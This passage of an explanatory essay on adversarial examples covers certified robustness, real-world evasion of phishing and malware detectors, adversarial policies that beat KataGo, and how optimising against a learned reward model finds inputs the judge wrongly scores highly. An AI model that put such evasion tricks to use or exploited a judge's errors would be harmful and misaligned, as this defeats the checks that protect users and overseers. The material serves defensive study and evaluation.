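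So most of this transformer's initial loss of ordinary accuracy came from too little data rather than from giving up useful features. Transformers need especially large training sets, so the effect may be smaller for other designs. Still, the experiment shows that making a model robust can reduce its ordinary accuracy by much more than the mismatch makes unavoidable.

But all these gains came through adversarial training, where more data should help under the mismatch reading too, because each image offers less usable information once fragile features are ruled out. The fragility reading would be favoured if the same 50 million images produced similar robustness under ordinary training. The failures of CLIP and other models trained on huge datasets suggest that they wouldn't, but those models differ from Wu's transformer in many other ways. Training one network twice on the same generated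 images, once with each objective, would be a fairer comparison.

### One budget at a time

Adversarial training protects against the attacks in its inner maximization, which searches a single set of changes. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ limit of 8/255 and the usual L2 limit of 0.5 each allow changes that the other excludes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. An attack within the L2 limit can move a single value by 127/255, almost 16 times the L∞ limit.

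A feature can therefore be robust under one norm and fragile under the other. Suppose a tint across the whole image shifts each of the 3,072 values by 5 steps toward the correct class. An L∞ attacker with 8 steps can reverse it. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move each value by only 2.3 steps when spreading the change evenly, so the tint survives. Now suppose a small mark shifts just four values by 50 steps each. The L∞ attacker can't reverse this, but the L2 attacker can, because it can move all four values by 64 steps. Training against L∞ attacks therefore favours dropping the tint and keeping the mark, while training against L2 attacks favours the opposite.

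Even under a single norm, protection can fade quickly as perturbations grow. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Crawford and colleagues tested lost most of its robust accuracy when the maximum perturbation doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. Training against larger perturbations doesn't always solve this, because it can teach the network to ignore changes that alter the true class.

### What a certificate guarantees

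A test with PGD or AutoAttack can show only that those attacks failed. *Randomised smoothing* can rule out every attack below a certain size. Engineers train a network on noisy images, then classify each new image by adding noise to many copies, often a thousand or so, and taking the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the leading answer on a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, the most common answer stays the same for every change δ with

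$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The noisy copies can be pictured as a round cloud centred on the image, which moves when the image is altered. The worst case is a flat boundary at a right angle to the movement, with a share $p$ of the cloud on the correct side. That boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre, so a shorter move leaves more than half of the cloud on the correct side.

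With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the guarantee covers L2 changes up to a length of 0.58. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this is less than 3/255 per value, so the guarantee does not cover an L∞ attack at 8/255. The guarantee is also statistical, because engineers have to estimate $p$ from samples. Even if the model gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, engineers can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which limits the guaranteed length to 0.62.

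A certificate guarantees that a network's answer is stable, but not that it is correct or based on the features people use. In the tint example, noise with σ = 0.25 moves each value by about 64 steps, but it moves the average over all 3,072 values by only about 1.2. A tint of 5 steps would remain easy to detect, so a smoothed network could still use a pattern that a person would ignore.

### Human judgment as a target

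A more direct way to address the mismatch would be to train networks on the responses of people or monkeys. Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that this would make a network immune to attack, since the neurons recorded in a monkey were also vulnerable. Those neurons were no more robust than adversarially trained networks, so copying them might improve which features a network uses without improving its robust accuracy.

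Robustness doesn't guarantee human-like answers either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) evaluates four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255 and 17 other robust networks from RobustBench. A network can resist every change within a perturbation budget and still sort images outside that budget by rules that people wouldn't accept. Robustness and human-like categorization are therefore separate aims, though the mismatch reading tends to combine them.

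Defences against small changes to photographs are easier to evaluate than most, because the limit on the change, ε, is a number and every test image has a label. Even so, experts miscalculated this limit by a factor of up to 20, and some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two requests for the same thing can differ in every word, so ε has no obvious equivalent for prompts. People can also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and therefore about whether an attack has succeeded.

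## Evidence and decisions in deployment

Published accounts of attacks on working systems rarely involve the small, computed perturbations that researchers study. But a model that relies on fragile patterns can fail without an attacker, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. The cause of the weakness therefore matters to anyone who must retrain a model, provide a backup for it, explain its answers or decide how far to trust its test results.

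### Attacks on commercial systems

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. The AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Searches returned two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Apruzzese wrote in slides for a conference talk that the group found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

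The group then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers and sends pages to human analysts when the result is uncertain. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages, and the result was uncertain for 9,174. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left the name out. None of these tricks requires computing a model's gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

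Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't rule out that attackers had used gradients, because a lucky guess and a computed change can look the same. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A well-computed attack would make the detector confident in the wrong answer, so no analyst would see the page. TNO (2024), a Dutch research organisation, likewise notes that the public knows little about which attacks criminals carry out. Newer papers don't provide the missing evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this.

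Attackers can also find adversarial examples without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants altered the code of ten phishing pages without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten past all seven detectors. The winning team of two used 320 queries over 42 days, while one person finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The altered pages were adversarial examples, except that the changes had no numerical limit.

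Other documented cases come from security researchers who reported a weakness to the vendor. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviews eight attacks described as realistic. In one, outsiders inspected the antivirus product Cylance and found text that it treated as a sign of safe software. Adding this text to malicious files made them pass as harmless. The mismatch reading describes this case well, because the text does indicate legitimate software in ordinary files, and the attacker forges that evidence. In another, outsiders built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter from information the product leaves in emails, and attacks computed on the copy also worked on the original.

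Attacks on physical objects look less practical. A printed pattern on a hat can hide its wearer from a face-recognition model, but the pattern worked much less well on other models, and a guard would notice it. A sound that fooled a speaker-verification system appeared to need a room of known size and a fixed distance to the microphone. By contrast, fraudsters who obtained 77 million dollars through a Chinese tax office's face-recognition check used stolen photographs and deepfakes. Those images did show the victims' faces, so neither explanation of adversarial examples applies to the theft.

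### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations can manage the risk without a robust model. They compare the expected cost of errors with and without one. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $k$ the cost of an error under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on others. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models cost the same when

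$$(1-p)(1-A)+kp=(1-p)(1-A+z)+kp(1-A+z)$$

which gives

$$z=\frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z = pA$. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, a robust model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worthwhile. Few robust models come that close to the accuracy of their ordinary counterparts. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 models, which would be worth accepting only if more than 8 per cent of inputs were attacks.

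The answer changes quickly with the harm a successful attack does. If that harm is ten times that of an ordinary error, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points of accuracy and still be the better choice, so a loss of 7.9 points is acceptable. But this calculation is generous about how many attacks the robust model withstands. If it withstands only 75 per cent, about the best result on CIFAR-10, the acceptable loss falls to 7.6 points and the ordinary model is again the better choice. An organisation would need to know $p$ and $k$ quite precisely to decide a case like this.

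Raff and colleagues prefer to reduce $p$. A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may query its model, add rules written by people, and carefully check a random sample of predictions. The check also gives an upper bound on how common attacks are. If auditors who can recognise an attack find none in 300 random predictions, they can be 95 per cent confident that attacks make up less than about 1 per cent of inputs. Facebook's system for stopping spam is similar. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, an attacker has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before the content classifier matters, and usually can't tell which check blocked the attempt.

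Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks, companies that supply models to others, and companies whose products customers can take apart, such as Cylance. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as other weaknesses disappear. They do not list hospitals. Someone who can secretly alter a scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record.

### Whether to retrain

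Raff and colleagues suggest, among other measures, retraining a model regularly, perhaps every quarter, so that attacks prepared against the old version stop working. Whether this helps depends on what the attacks exploit. Nakkiran's model-specific attacks almost never fooled a newly trained network, while ordinary PGD attacks often did. Retraining on similar data stops model-specific attacks from working, but the new model will probably learn the same predictive patterns as the old one and remain vulnerable to ordinary PGD attacks.

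Suppose a hospital's pneumonia classifier gives a different answer after slight changes to a scan. Engineers could train a few more networks from different random starts, preferably on scans of other patients, and test them on the altered scans. If only the original network fails, fitting a smoother function or averaging several networks may be enough to fix the problem.

If the other networks fail too, the engineers could repeat the fixed-target relabelling experiment, altering pneumonia scans toward "clear" and clear scans toward "pneumonia". If a network trained on the relabelled scans then classified ordinary scans with high accuracy, fragile but predictive patterns would be the cause, and more training on similar scans would only teach these patterns better. Accuracy at or below chance would suggest a defect that the networks share, perhaps from their design or training method.

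If the patterns are predictive, the hospital has to change the data or the objective to stop the model from using them. It could add scans from other scanners, where the pattern doesn't match the diagnosis, or use adversarial training and accept some loss of accuracy. It could also keep the pattern, which is useful evidence if nobody is likely to attack the model and every future scan will come from the same machine. But Mouton and colleagues found that a network's advantage on clean tissue slides reversed when image quality changed, so the hospital should at least repeat its tests whenever it changes equipment.

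### A second model as a check

A second classifier protects patients only to the extent that it catches cases the first one misses. Suppose the hospital buys a second pneumonia classifier and sends a patient home only if both models classify the scan as clear. In this example, with invented figures, each model misses 500 of every 10,000 scans that show pneumonia. If their errors are independent, the second model misses 5 per cent of the scans that the first one misses, so both miss 25 of the 10,000.

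Now suppose that 400 of each model's 500 misses are on the same scans, because those scans lack a faint pattern that both models rely on. Each model misses another 100 of the remaining 9,600 scans independently of the other, so both miss about one of these. The pair then misses about 401 scans, 16 times as many as before, although each model's accuracy is unchanged.

An attack makes the difference larger in absolute terms. Suppose an attack computed on the first model fools it on 9,000 of the 10,000 scans. The table compares a second model that the attack doesn't affect with one that it fools on 60 per cent of those 9,000.

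| Invented example, per 10,000 scans showing pneumonia | First model misses | Both miss, independent errors | Both miss, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scans | 500 | 25 | 401 |
| Scans attacked through the first model | 9,000 | 450 | 5,400 |

The hospital can estimate the first row by counting the labelled scans that both models get wrong. But a good result there doesn't guarantee a good result for the second row. If both models use a pattern that is nearly always present in the hospital's own scans, their few errors may look independent until a new scanner blurs the pattern and both fail together. The hospital therefore needs to test the models together on scans from elsewhere and, if attacks are a concern, on attacks computed on one model at a time.

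Adding a second network with a different design offers less protection than one might expect, because attacks often transfer between designs. A check that uses other evidence, such as a blood test or the patient's symptoms, is less likely to share the first network's weakness. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the model's answer is also less likely to share it, because faint patterns hardly affect people's decisions. If adversarial examples reflect model fragility, a second network trained from a new random start could be enough, but only if the first network's flaws don't come from the data or design the two share.

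### Explanations that are faithful and readable

Doctors may want to know why a classifier reported pneumonia. Many tools produce a map of the pixels that most affected the result. For an ordinary network, such a map can look like noise, so some methods favour explanations that look sensible to people. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these methods hide features the model uses. If the model relies on patterns that people can't interpret, a complete explanation of its output will include them.

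Suppose the classifier reports pneumonia when a score exceeds 5. On one scan, a visible cloudy area contributes 3 points and a faint texture across the lung contributes 4. A map that highlights only the cloudy area will make sense to the doctor, but 3 points alone would not have produced the diagnosis. A map that also highlights the texture is faithful to the model, but the doctor can't judge whether the texture is a good reason for the diagnosis. Engineers can test whether a map is faithful by blanking out everything it doesn't highlight and checking whether the model gives the same answer, though the blanking may also affect the answer.

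Ilyas and colleagues concluded that developers can't add faithful, readable explanations to a finished model and have to consider them during training. An adversarially trained network relies more on patterns that people recognise, so a readable map of it can also be more faithful, but the map describes a different model from the one standard training would produce, and usually a less accurate one.

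If the noise in the map came from quirks of one training run, engineers could remove it more simply by averaging the maps of several networks. The quirks would cancel without hiding any evidence about the disease. The hospital would then also have to use the networks' average answer, because the averaged map wouldn't describe any one of them.

### What a high test score leaves open

A company that buys a phishing detector can't conclude from high accuracy on test pages that the product recognises logos roughly as the company's customers do. If the test pages come from the same sources as the training pages, any pattern that predicts the label in one set will also predict it in the other, whether or not people use that pattern. Blurring was among the most common tricks in the pages that confused the commercial detector, although customers can still recognise a blurred logo.

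Test accuracy can also hide flaws that have nothing to do with predictive patterns, as it did for the network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on two spheres. The score is therefore insufficient on either reading, but the test that the buyer should add depends on the reading. To find flaws in the fit, the buyer needs to search for errors near ordinary pages. Finding out which evidence the detector uses requires pages on which the possible kinds of evidence disagree, such as a familiar logo on an unfamiliar layout.

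### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat one of these programs, KataGo. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. But one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the same kind of opponent by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

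The opponent lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to detect that it is about to lose the whole ring, a danger that people can easily learn to spot. Every position is legal and arose from both players' moves, not from altering an input within a budget, and the rules of the game determine whether KataGo's evaluation is correct.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already created the first by adding hand-written ring positions to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining KataGo against it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on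 large groups. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers, which could query the defended program but not compute its gradients. The table gives some of the results. "Visits" measure how much the defended program searches before each move.

| Defence | Method of the new attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91 |
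| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81 |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78 |

All three defences failed against new attackers, though retraining made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits. After each round of retraining, the program beat the attackers it had already faced, usually more than 95 per cent of the time with enough search. But it didn't learn a general rule about rings, so an attacker could still defeat it with a ring of a different size or one with other stones inside. Training the attacker that won 81 per cent of its games took less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defended program.

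The mismatch reading explains some of this. A local rule for judging whether a group is safe may work in nearly all of a program's games against itself. Such a rule would be a predictive pattern that fails when an opponent targets it. Several programs from different developers share the weakness, and the original attacker, without further training, beat the transformer in 2.5 per cent of games, so the cause is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program faces only an opponent with the same blind spots.

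But when KataGo loses the ring, it has made a mistake by the rules of Go, not just by human convention, and a program that judged rings correctly would play better. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust performance. KataGo also lacks a feature that people use, whereas the mismatch reading concerns extra features that people don't use. The weakness is therefore a defect, as in the fragility reading, though neither more self-play nor a different network removed it. Researchers could learn more by checking whether the rule that leads KataGo to misjudge rings also predicts the winner in ordinary games.

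### Optimising against a learned judge

Developers often use one model to judge another. A reward model, for example, learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate an answer, and developers train a second model to produce answers that score highly. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that adversarial examples matter here because a judge may be right on virtually all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search, since the search will produce inputs unlike those that people rated.

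Suppose a judge wrongly gives its top score to one plan in a million. A test on 1,000 random plans will miss the flaw 99.9 per cent of the time. A search through 10 million plans will include about ten of these plans, and if they outscore every good plan, the search will choose one of them even without an attacker.

The remedy again depends on the cause. If each judge has its own accidental errors, developers can average the scores of several judges trained from different random starts, since few bad plans will score well with all of them. But if the judges have all learned that people prefer, say, confident answers, the average will reward confidence as much as a single judge does, and developers would have to collect ratings of answers that are confident and wrong.

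The essay describes a 2018 disagreement between two writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, about whether training can remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected that however much computing power developers realistically added, learned functions would keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough model and enough data. The essay leans toward Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks also change what people see.

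That evidence concerns limited changes to the pixels of photographs, so it gives little reason for confidence about judges, and the essay includes no measurements of reward models. One reader noted in a comment on the essay that adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct label for every attacked input. A slightly altered photograph of a cat can keep the label "cat", but a search over plans has no such limit, and people would have to rate each new plan and could rate it wrongly.

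The Go experiments may be the closest measurement, because a Go program also uses a network to evaluate positions, and the attackers learned to reach positions that it misjudged. The correct answer was readily available because the rules of Go determine who wins, yet after nine rounds of retraining, a new attacker could still find errors. A judge of written answers or plans has no such rules to supply the correct answer.

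### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against several named kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

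The article lists "model flaws" next to adversarial examples but doesn't say whether an adversarial example results from a flaw or from predictive evidence that people don't use. It also says providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup plans. But a second classifier trained on the same scans might look like redundancy even if it shares the first one's weakness.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary guide to attacks and countermeasures. It sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories help a security team describe who might attack and how, but they don't separate attacks by cause. An attack that exploits one network's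 quirk and an attack that fakes a predictive feature can therefore fall into the same category, even though retraining may stop only the first.
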